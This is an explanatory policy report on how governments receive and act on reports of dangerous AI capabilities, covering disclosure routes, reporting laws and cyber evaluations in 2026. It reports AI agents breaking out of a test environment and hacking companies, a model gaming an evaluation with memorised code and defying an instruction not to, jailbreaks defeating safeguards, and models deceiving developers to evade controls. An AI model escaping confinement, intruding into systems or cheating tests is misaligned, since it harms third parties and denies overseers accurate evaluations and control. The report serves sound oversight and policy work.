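# How governments respond to newly discovered AI capabilities: emergency action and longer-term policy

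## Capability reports and the two kinds of government response

Governments sometimes learn that an AI model can do something dangerous before anyone has done harm with it. For example, a company's testers may find that a new model can break into computer networks, or outside biologists may find that it helps design a virus, and someone tells officials. The officials may act within hours, such as by making the company cut off access, or spend years working on a law. Often they have to do both based on the same information. Most such cases concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because new abilities usually appear there first.

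A dual-use capability is something a model can do that is useful for defence or ordinary work but can also cause serious harm. The usual example is finding flaws in software, since engineers who patch flaws and criminals who exploit them both need to find them first. (In export law, the term more often means goods with both commercial and military uses.) *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) takes its working definition from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The definition gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The order was in force only until January 2025 (*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, 2025). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists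 much the same abilities and adds psychological manipulation and AI research.

O'Brien's team interviewed 66 experts, many of whom independently complained that the existing definitions were too vague. A company that cannot tell what counts may send officials too many reports to protect itself, or stay silent because it fears that a report would fall outside legal protection. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) avoids this problem by narrowly defining a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber abilities pass a threshold set by a classified test. An equally serious biological capability falls outside that definition.

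### Capability reports and incident reports

A capability report informs a government of what an AI model can do and includes the evidence, whether or not any harm has happened. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong with an AI system.

Two events in computer security in 2026 illustrate the difference between capability reports and incident reports. In April, Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware (*Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, 2026). Evidence of that ability, given to officials, is a capability report, even if nobody ever carries out an attack. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that work through a task with tools and little supervision) broke out of a test environment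 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Israel National News (*Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*, 2026). An account of that attack is an incident report. The attack is also evidence of what such agents can do, so it can lead to both kinds of report.

Incident reports and capability reports need different information. Incident-reporting frameworks all include a timeline, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), and the European Commission asks separately for the start date, the end date and the date of detection, but a capability has no end date. O'Brien's team would have a capability report include evaluators' tests and results, the developer's current and planned safeguards, and the computing power used in training. The computing power gives officials some idea of how many other developers could build the same thing.

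The law also treats capabilities and outcomes differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts prohibitions by their target and finds that a ban on a capability implies testing beforehand, while a ban on an outcome implies incident reporting and liability. It adopts the OECD's threshold for serious incidents, which includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. A newly discovered capability meets none of these conditions, so a government that collects only incident reports learns of it only after someone has used it.

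Most existing reporting systems cover incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how governments overseeing other fields gather reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses once a product is in use. The best-known collection for AI is the AI Incident Database. When Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues examined it in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), they found that it held more than 2,000 reports and covered only tangible harms from deployed systems. Their own scheme lists "dual-use and dangerous capabilities" separately from "concrete harms and safety incidents". *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of both, and warns that without it a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

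### How evaluators find a capability, and why they sometimes find it late

In an evaluation, testers try to get a model to do a task that stands in for a real danger, such as breaking into a practice network. They usually give the model many attempts and whatever tools an attacker would have, then compare the result with a threshold or with what skilled people can do. Developers run these tests themselves and also hire outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit research group. Governments have set up their own testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department.

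The hard part is elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model that may not show it at the first attempt. A model that fails a task today may pass it after further training on specialised data, or with scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools and work in steps. A pass therefore shows that the model has the ability, but a fail shows only that these testers did not bring it out with these methods. The Singapore Consensus accepts that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

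Some capabilities are discovered only after release, because a released model has far more users than any test team has members, and some of them build things with it that the developer never tried. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a system that provided bomb-making instructions when asked in an unusual form, which nobody noticed until the system was public. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that abilities can also appear abruptly from one model to the next. Gradual gains may be harder to catch. Several of O'Brien's interviewees worried about small improvements that add up over successive models, none of them large enough to raise concern on its own.

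Jailbreaks make capability reports even harder to interpret. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. It changes who can use an ability the model already had. Officials may therefore learn much more from a jailbreak report about the developer's safeguards than about the model's abilities.

Even when a test result is clear, the person who receives a capability report usually has no agreed measure of how dangerous the ability is. *The Closing Window* notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that nobody has a reliable way to turn a score into a level of risk.

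### Emergency response and policy response

In this literature, the distinction between two kinds of government response comes from a single sentence in which O'Brien and colleagues argue that current information on capabilities helps officials with "both short-term emergency response and longer-term policy response". They do not define either term or ask how the two might interfere with each other, but their two invented scenarios list immediate and longer-term responses separately. In the cyber scenario, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) checks the finding and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security. Later, agencies use the model to find and patch flaws in critical infrastructure, and policymakers set security requirements for developers. The scenario moves from the first stage to the second without effort, but a real government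 would find that transition difficult.

Other work has addressed one kind of response or the other. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) covers detecting and responding to urgent threats to national security. Kolt and colleagues focus more on giving policymakers enough knowledge to design regulation. Here, an emergency measure is an action that a government takes within hours to weeks of a capability report, meant to limit harm while officials learn more. Lasting policy is a rule, standard, law or programme that is meant to stay in force and that governments usually take months or years to make.

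O'Brien's team also drew up a table of possible responses. It groups government actions by purpose, so asking a company to guard its model better and passing legislation are in the same group. Sorting the eleven actions by speed separates these two. The original table gives no durations, so the times here are rough estimates.

| Government action | Earliest useful result | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
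| Request or compel stronger security around the model | Days for a request | Compulsion needs a legal power that already exists |
| Warn other governments that the capability may affect | Days | Secrecy rules and existing ties |
| Gather intelligence on foreign use | Days to begin, with no natural end | Agencies already do this work |
| Add export controls | Hours for an order to one company, months for a general rule | Existing export law |
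| Order tests of comparable models | Weeks | Access to the models and skilled staff |
| Use the capability for defence, for example to find and patch flaws | Weeks to begin, months to finish | Owners of the affected systems must install the patches |
| Request or compel outside firms to guard against misuse, for example by screening DNA orders | Weeks for a request, longer for new screening methods | Research, and the firms' willingness |
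| Study the effect on critical infrastructure | Months | The number and age of the systems |
| Show other states that the government will not use the capability as a weapon | Months to years | Trust between states |
| Pass legislation, for example to create an oversight body | A year or more | The legislature |
| Negotiate an international framework | Years | Agreement among states |

Two of the entries use the words "request or compel", and the difference affects how quickly a government can act. It can make a request the same day, but it can compel as quickly only if a legislature has already granted it the power. This is why *AI Emergency Preparedness* recommends that governments have the necessary information and authority before an emergency begins. Chinese emergency law makes preparation part of the response. The first of its four phases is prevention and preparedness, and the second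 is monitoring and early warning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes placing capability tests, thresholds and planned safeguards in these two phases.

Companies can act fastest. A developer can restrict access to a model or withdraw it, and a firm that rents out computing power can refuse to run it. No government action in the table directly switches a model off. Export controls come closest, and O'Brien's team listed them as a way to slow foreign actors. In June 2026, a US export control directive barred foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models, and the company disabled both for every customer to ensure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

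The deadlines in Executive Order 14409 provide a rough check on the slower estimates. The order allows 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and 60 days to develop the classified test and a voluntary framework around it. These deadlines are short for ordinary policymaking but far too long for a capability that hostile actors could use within a week.

### What a successful response depends on

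These actions help only if they take effect before somebody exploits the capability. O'Brien and colleagues say this is possible only if, until countermeasures are ready, hostile actors either do not know that the capability is available or have no access to a system that has it.

Ignorance of a capability can end within hours if an employee leaks it, a spy reports it or a researcher posts a demonstration online, and no government can reverse that. Lack of access usually ends more slowly. Thieves may copy the model's parameters, a company may let too many of its staff use the model, or other developers may train an equivalent as techniques spread and computing gets cheaper. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters from the day of release, and nobody can recall them. Mythos Preview's abilities were public knowledge from April, so the only protection was limiting access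 to a short list of organisations, roughly 50 at first and 200 from June, according to Mondaq, in *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

O'Brien's team adds a third condition in a footnote. If the danger is that people lose control of the model itself, the developer's security must be good enough to contain the model. Keeping the finding from outsiders does not help meet this condition.

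Both main preconditions give officials lead time, which shrinks whether or not they use it, so they have reason to act quickly. They also have reason to keep the capability secret. Publication ends the first precondition, and disclosure indirectly threatens the second, because rivals who hear that a capability exists know what to steal or try to build. An official who thinks only about the emergency will tell only a few people, and will do so quickly.

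Longer-term policy, by contrast, requires evidence that legislators and the affected companies can see and dispute, because a statute binds companies that had no part in the original report and stays in force long after the model that prompted it is obsolete. US Representative Ted Lieu told POLITICO, in an interview quoted by O'Brien's team, that being scared of frontier models was not enough for him to write a law, and that he would need to know what threat or harm the law was meant to stop. Anthropic made a similar demand in June 2026, accepting that government should be able to block unsafe deployments but asking that it do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

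Governments can keep information secret after the emergency that justified the secrecy has ended. When the administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August, an official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen it either. There are good reasons to classify the test itself, since publishing a threshold shows adversaries what to aim for, but they apply much less to the procedure that companies will follow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith", and outsiders had little other basis for trusting this framework.

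The conflict is real, but there are options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Kolt and colleagues would give commercially sensitive development details only to government, and share information on risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts who can keep it secure. The Singapore Consensus suggests that some research on assessing dangerous capabilities is in everyone's interest, but that methods for drawing out more of them may be too sensitive to share. Officials could therefore often publish that a model has an ability, and roughly how strong it is, while withholding the method for drawing it out. Doing so removes the first precondition, so it is safe only while the second still holds or once the countermeasures are in place.

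### Calendar of the main events in 2026

- **April:** Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to selected partners.
- **2 June:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **12 to 30 June:** a US directive suspends access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **August:** a White House official confirms that the voluntary testing framework is complete.

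## Getting a report to the people who can act on it

The people who discover a dangerous capability are rarely the ones who can limit the harm. For example, a tester may find that a model can break into the control systems of power stations, but only the stations' operators can fix the flaws it exploits, and they may never have heard of the model. Some office has to get the finding to the people who can act on it while keeping it from criminals and hostile states.

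O'Brien and colleagues designed a way to get reports to the people who can act on them, and revised it in response to their interviewees' criticisms. They borrowed the basic idea from computer security, where researchers report a flaw privately to the software's maker so that the maker can release a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, turned the design into a shorter proposal for the US Congress.

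### From finder to defender

The finder is whoever first identifies a capability, usually the developer's own test team, but it can also be a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder sends the evidence to the developer and to a coordinator, an office that collects and sorts reports and passes the serious ones to defenders. A defender is any agency, company or operator able to reduce the harm, including the developer.

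The coordinator would first decide what kind of danger a report describes, because that determines which agency leads the response. O'Brien's team tentatively assigned reports about biological weapons to the Department of Health and Human Services, cyberattacks to CISA and nuclear weapons to the National Nuclear Security Administration. Each lead agency would run a standing group of other agencies and private firms, so the coordinator could alert them all with one message. No existing agency is responsible for models that act on their own or escape control, so the coordinator's staff would handle those reports. Reports of threats that could kill hundreds of people or more would go up to the President and the National Security Council.

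To rate urgency, the team suggested adapting a method that CISA uses to sort software flaws by the response they need, with labels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". The labels still need agreed definitions, because one official might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At the upper end, that is more than one report a week for each staff member. They proposed placing it in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, because BIS already received reports from developers. The longer study left the choice open. CAISI's predecessor was also a candidate, and companies might have spoken to it more freely because its parent agency is not a regulator. CISA had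 the best links to other agencies and private firms.

In the study's cyber scenario, the reporting route works as intended. While a model is still being trained, its developer's testers find that it can detect and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA, and the checks and repairs follow. A year later, a hostile country builds a similarly capable model and attacks US infrastructure with it, but achieves very little because the main flaws have been fixed.

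This works because the company tests early, reports promptly and has a year's lead over its adversary. In the study's other scenario, academic researchers instead discover that a biological design tool can produce candidate viruses, and forecasts suggest that many others could build an equivalent within 6 to 12 months. The academics tell the company, which tells the coordinator if the law requires it to. Otherwise, the academics may have to go to the coordinator themselves as whistleblowers. Reporting through the company takes longer, and the company may have commercial reasons to wait.

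### Where the route was broken in 2024

O'Brien's team found four gaps in the US system at the time, including ones in evaluation and reporting. In evaluation, definitions were vague, and a test built for one company's model often did not work on another's. Companies feared that reporting would leak trade secrets and, in some cases, lead to punishment, while independent researchers had no obvious office to contact. Many employees and contractors had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no whistleblower protection.

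The third gap was in coordination. Executive Order 14110 required developers to give BIS safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But Kraprayoon and colleagues noted that BIS had neither the mandate nor the resources to coordinate, and that it shared little with other agencies. The legal basis was also weak, because the order relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that earlier administrations had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. The reporting requirement ended with the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

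The last gap was in defence, where no agency was responsible for some dangers. The design assigns each of these dangers to an agency, but that agency also needs a plan for the particular capability. O'Brien's team found that government and company plans were too general for this.

### Who else should hear

Kolt and colleagues proposed sending reports to more recipients. Cybersecurity or biosecurity agencies might receive reports in their fields directly rather than through a central office. Other participating developers and independent experts would also learn about dangerous capabilities, but a developer would have to contribute its own reports to receive this information.

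A central office helps most when the finder is an outsider. A large developer can work out that a cyber finding belongs with CISA, but an academic may not know whom to call and may post the result online instead. For large companies, going straight to the specialists saves a step. The two schemes are compatible here, because O'Brien's team would let companies keep their direct contacts as long as they report to at least the coordinator.

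Deciding whether to tell rival developers is harder. If one model can design viruses, others of similar size may be able to as well, and their developers can check sooner than any government. But every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and companies have been unsure whether antitrust law lets them share such results. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from the copies that rivals receive, though they accept that rivals may still identify the developer from the tests. If a capability would be easy to copy once known, it is safer for officials to ask the other developers to run a specific test without telling them why.

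Kolt and colleagues leave open when a developer should report. Developers could have to report a set number of days before release, or whenever a model crosses a threshold of capability or risk. A threshold is harder to define but suits emergencies better, because someone can steal a model months before its planned release, and some models are never released.

### What the law requires

Most of the laws now in place set deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, but it does not apply until 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act*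 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June, and it had not moved past introduction by late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, was in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

| Law or bill | Deadline and recipient | Does a capability alone trigger a report? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Not an incident report, but large developers send regular summaries of risk assessments | In force |
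| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay; two weeks to notify the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold | Indirectly, because the threshold uses computing power as a sign of capability | These duties have applied since August 2025 |
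| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Not an incident report, but developers give the AI Office a report on each model around its release | Voluntary way of complying with the Act |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days to the Commerce Department, sooner if serious harm is imminent; Commerce then tells Congress within 48 hours or 30 days | Yes | Bill in House committee |
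| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours to a new Commerce under secretary | Three of its four incident triggers need no harm | Bill in House committee |

California law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's parameters or a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. All four appear in the state's whistleblower law, reproduced on FindLaw, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same deception trigger in New York. A developer whose model could break into every major web browser would therefore have no incident to report in either state if nobody had used the ability and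 the model had not deceived anyone.

Both states do collect some information on capabilities, but slowly. Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, must send California officials summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of a model. They must do this every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, so a finding could be nearly that old when officials see it. Developers must also publish a report on a new model's capabilities before release, according to Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law*. That report is useful for lasting policy but comes too late for an emergency, because hostile actors can read it on the same day as officials.

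In a companion version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators wrote that reporting would let government monitor the emergence of dangerous advanced capabilities. The law's short deadlines are narrower than that purpose because they depend on an incident.

The House bill is the only text in the table that sets a fast deadline for reporting a capability itself. It covers abilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important systems, or help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons they could not otherwise make. It also covers models that can speed up AI research, but only if the model showed this ability "when unprompted". That is a large exception, because developers mostly learn what a model can do for research by prompting it to do research tasks.

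The bill's drafting has other problems. The seven days begin when a developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred", which makes sense for a theft but is awkward for an ability that grew over several versions. Commerce would have to tell Congress within 48 hours only about reports involving an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. A dangerous ability in an unreleased, well-guarded model might not qualify, and Commerce would then have 30 days. The department would also have 180 days after enactment to decide which models the law covers. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, that deadline would fall in June 2027.

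The bill would also limit how officials could use a report. They could use it to respond to or prevent a risk, but no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company that sent it, or to bring an enforcement action against that company except over the reporting duty itself. This could encourage companies to be frank, but officials who wanted to make a lasting rule for the reporting company would have to gather the same evidence another way. The bill leaves unclear whether an order to restrict a model after a report would count as preventing a risk or as regulating the developer.

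### Government testing without a report

Officials do not need a report if they test the model themselves. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI signed further agreements in May 2026. When government testers find a capability under such an agreement, the Commerce Department has the evidence from the start, and nobody at the company has to decide whether it is worth reporting.

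The agreements are voluntary, like the 30-day access in Executive Order 14409, and CAISI can find only the capabilities its testers have the time and skill to elicit. It may also get a model late, because a company can use a new model internally for months before offering it for testing. In the cyber scenario, the discovery comes partway through training. The agreements fill the reporting gap but not the coordination gap, because CAISI would still have to pass its findings to CISA or another defender.

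O'Brien's team suggested stationing government auditors in each leading company to watch its tests and see the results, so that they could learn of a capability during training. The team thought this would probably need a different agency, since CAISI's parent agency is not a regulator. It would also need more trust from companies, because the auditors would be working close to their most valuable secrets.

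Access agreements and reporting laws work best together because government testers can catch what a company missed or chose not to report, and reporting laws cover models that the testers never receive.

### What a useful report contains

In an emergency, the recipient has to decide quickly who must act and how soon. Four items matter most:

- **The model:** its exact version and its developer, because a small update or a different set of tools can change what it can do.
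- **Access:** who can use it now, how well the developer protects its parameters, and whether the finding depends on a jailbreak that others could repeat.
- **Reproducible evidence:** the task, the tools, the number of attempts and the success rate, in enough detail for another team to repeat the test.
- **The planned release date:** this is often the best available estimate of when the developer's own control over access will weaken.

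Neither the reporting form that O'Brien's team sketched nor the list in the House bill includes the release date, although the Commerce Department could add it. The state laws require even less. New York's incident reports must give the date, why the event qualifies, a short statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An official could tell from such a report that something had gone wrong, but could not use it to repeat a test.

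Reproducible evidence includes the sensitive method for drawing out the capability. The coordinator should therefore receive only enough information to sort the report, and the full method should go straight to the team that will check it. O'Brien's team made a similar point about minimizing what the coordinator receives.

Officials writing lasting policy need comparisons more than speed. A single alarming result may justify an urgent call to CISA, but a legislator also needs to know how earlier models and competitors' models scored on the same test, and how fast scores are rising. Without the trend, legislators can't judge whether a rule will cover one company or twenty by the time it takes effect.

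The conditions of the test matter just as much. Kolt and colleagues propose that reports on biological capabilities describe the size and skills of the test team, any extra training or tools the model received, and how much it improved on methods that do not use AI. Officials can learn little about what one amateur could do from a score that ten specialists achieved with custom software.

The two proposals differ on whether developers should report technical secrets. Kolt and colleagues would have developers tell the government about a model's architecture, training data and training methods, so that officials understand the technology they may have to regulate. O'Brien's team would leave these details out of capability reports because rivals and foreign spies would want to steal them. For an emergency report, O'Brien's team has the better case, since CISA can fix a flaw without knowing how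 the developer trained the model that found it. Officials who later need such details to write a rule can ask for them separately, under less time pressure.

Waiting until a report is complete would defeat its purpose. The House bill sensibly directs Commerce to accept first reports with facts missing and to require supplements as more is learned. An emergency report can then be short, with the comparisons sent later.

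### Too many reports, too few, or too late

Companies are likely to over-report if they face heavy penalties for staying silent and none for reporting needlessly. The House bill would allow penalties of up to $2 million for a violation, with each further day counting as a separate offence. It covers anything that "could materially enable" a serious cyberattack, so a cautious lawyer would report almost every improvement in a model's coding. O'Brien's team pointed to the CyberTipline, the US system for reports of child sexual abuse material, as an example of the problems that large volumes of reports cause. They suggested giving known evaluators an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue. This would save time, but it would also delay a warning from an unknown researcher, who might be the only person to have noticed the problem.

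Under-reporting is harder to detect. Companies may fear leaks and punishment, and Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may also discourage developers from testing thoroughly. The House bill has this weakness because its deadline starts only when the developer knows or reasonably believes there is something to report, so a company that never looks for a biological capability can stay within the law for a long time. A hired evaluator may also think a result is serious when the company does not, and in 2024 O'Brien's team found no clear way to settle such a dispute. Independent government tests are the best check on both problems, since they do not rely on the company to look for a capability or to judge how serious a result is.

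Delay can begin before a company knows there is anything to report. After OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber tests and found three cases since April in which its models had entered other companies' systems, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident puts no pressure on the company to carry out such a review.

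A portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, so there was delay both before and after discovery. Because this was an incident, it is weak evidence of how fast the company would report a new capability, but it is a useful test of the deadlines.

OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government at least ten days later. That delay is longer than New York's 72-hour deadline and the House bill's seven days, and longer than California's 15 days unless the company found out on or after 26 August. None of these deadlines would have helped Australia, because they apply to reports to American authorities, and access that injured nobody would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California. At least another month passed between the access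 and its discovery, a period that none of the three deadlines covers. The delay before discovery could be much longer for an undiscovered capability, because there is no break-in for the system's owner to notice.

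## Checking a report and working out how much time there is

Officials who receive a capability report need to know whether it is right, but checking it uses up time that defenders may need. They have five questions to answer:

1. Is the finding real?
2. Is the ability new?
3. Do other models have it?
4. Who can use it now?
5. When will that change?

The order of the questions matters because answering an early one can settle the later ones. If the finding is false, officials don't need to go further. If anyone can already download a model with the same ability, restricting one company's model protects almost nobody, and officials should focus on warning defenders. They should still ask the developer on the first day who has access, though, because it can usually answer in a single phone call.

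### Is the finding real?

Government testers can repeat the developer's test with the same model version and tools. This catches mistakes in how the test was run or scored, but not flaws in its design. Testers can instead run a different test of the same ability. That takes much longer unless they already have one, but it shows whether the ability extends beyond the developer's example.

UK AISI already had its own tests when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the results. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on short expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, with each step depending on earlier ones. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

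Each attempt is a fresh start, with the same tools and a fixed limit on computing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers group the 32 steps into nine milestones and score a model on how far it gets, so they can compare models that never finish. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). It finished three times, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. So Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps, and most of its lead came from the three complete runs.

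Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If three of the ten succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). This imprecision hardly matters for an emergency decision, since an attacker can also try ten times and may need only one success. It matters more when a tester finds nothing, because if the true rate is 30%, a tester who makes only five attempts has about a one in six chance of seeing no complete run.

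The test was easier than a real attack because the network had no human defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and said it was unsure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

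In another way, the test probably understated the model's ability, because its results were still improving when it reached the computing limit. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar effect in a separate study. It measured the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take human experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours on this measure with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. An official comparing two test results should ask how much computing each attempt was allowed.

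UK AISI's one clear negative result came in April, when Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the stronger version was the one Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April, and the weaker one was an early internal copy. If so, the government's first published result described a weaker model than the one already in use.

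A passing result can also be misleading. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, asked GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), to find flaws that the testers had planted in published code. The model had seen much of the original code in training. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of those runs, the recalled code only confirmed what the model had already worked out, so not all of them were false passes. Cutting off internet access would not have solved the problem, because the model was recalling code from its training. When Irregular told it not to reproduce memorised code, it repeatedly did so anyway. Testers need to use unpublished tasks and read how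 the model reached its answer.

Computing is a minor expense in checking a report. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cost of one 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so ten would cost less than $1,000. A realistic test network and people who can interpret the results are much harder to get at short notice, so a seven-day check is plausible only for abilities the testers have prepared for.

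### Is it new, and do other models have it?

A report that a model is "good at hacking" may combine an old ability with a new one. Epoch AI separated finding a software flaw from building an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. On its combined index of about fifteen cyber tests, most of them about exploits, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% interval was wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even the low end suggests a real jump.

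The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but people were also searching much harder because Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access, came with up to $100 million in credits. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. The start-up AISLE also claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one.

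Restricting Mythos Preview could delay criminals who wanted to use it to build exploits. It would do much less to stop them finding flaws, because they could already use other models for that. Software makers therefore had to speed up their repairs whether or not the model was restricted.

Rival closed models can catch up quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement, and it became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one company's models. OpenAI could still limit misuse by controlling access and blocking users, but an order aimed only at Anthropic would not have covered GPT-5.5.

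In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued prematurely that open-weight models had caught up with closed ones. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber when it came out, but CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the best closed US models. According to The Decoder, UK AISI and CAISI then jointly tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

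Uren's argument became much stronger in August, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that in a test the model built exploits for part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran that comparison and competes with Zhipu, so officials should want independent confirmation. CAISI did its own assessment in September and ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on cyber. This is evidence that the model is strong, but does not show that it equals Mythos Preview.

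### Who can use it, and when will that change?

To establish who has access, officials need more than a customer list. They need to know who can use the ability with the safeguards off, which may include the developer's staff, its contractors, anyone who has stolen a copy and anyone who knows a working jailbreak. Almost anyone with enough computing power can do this with GLM-5.3. In the post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple methods got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

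The developer's release is the easiest change to predict and to postpone. Nobody can forecast a theft with any confidence. The arrival of an equivalent open-weight model is harder to predict than the release but easier than a theft, because researchers have measured how long earlier ones took.

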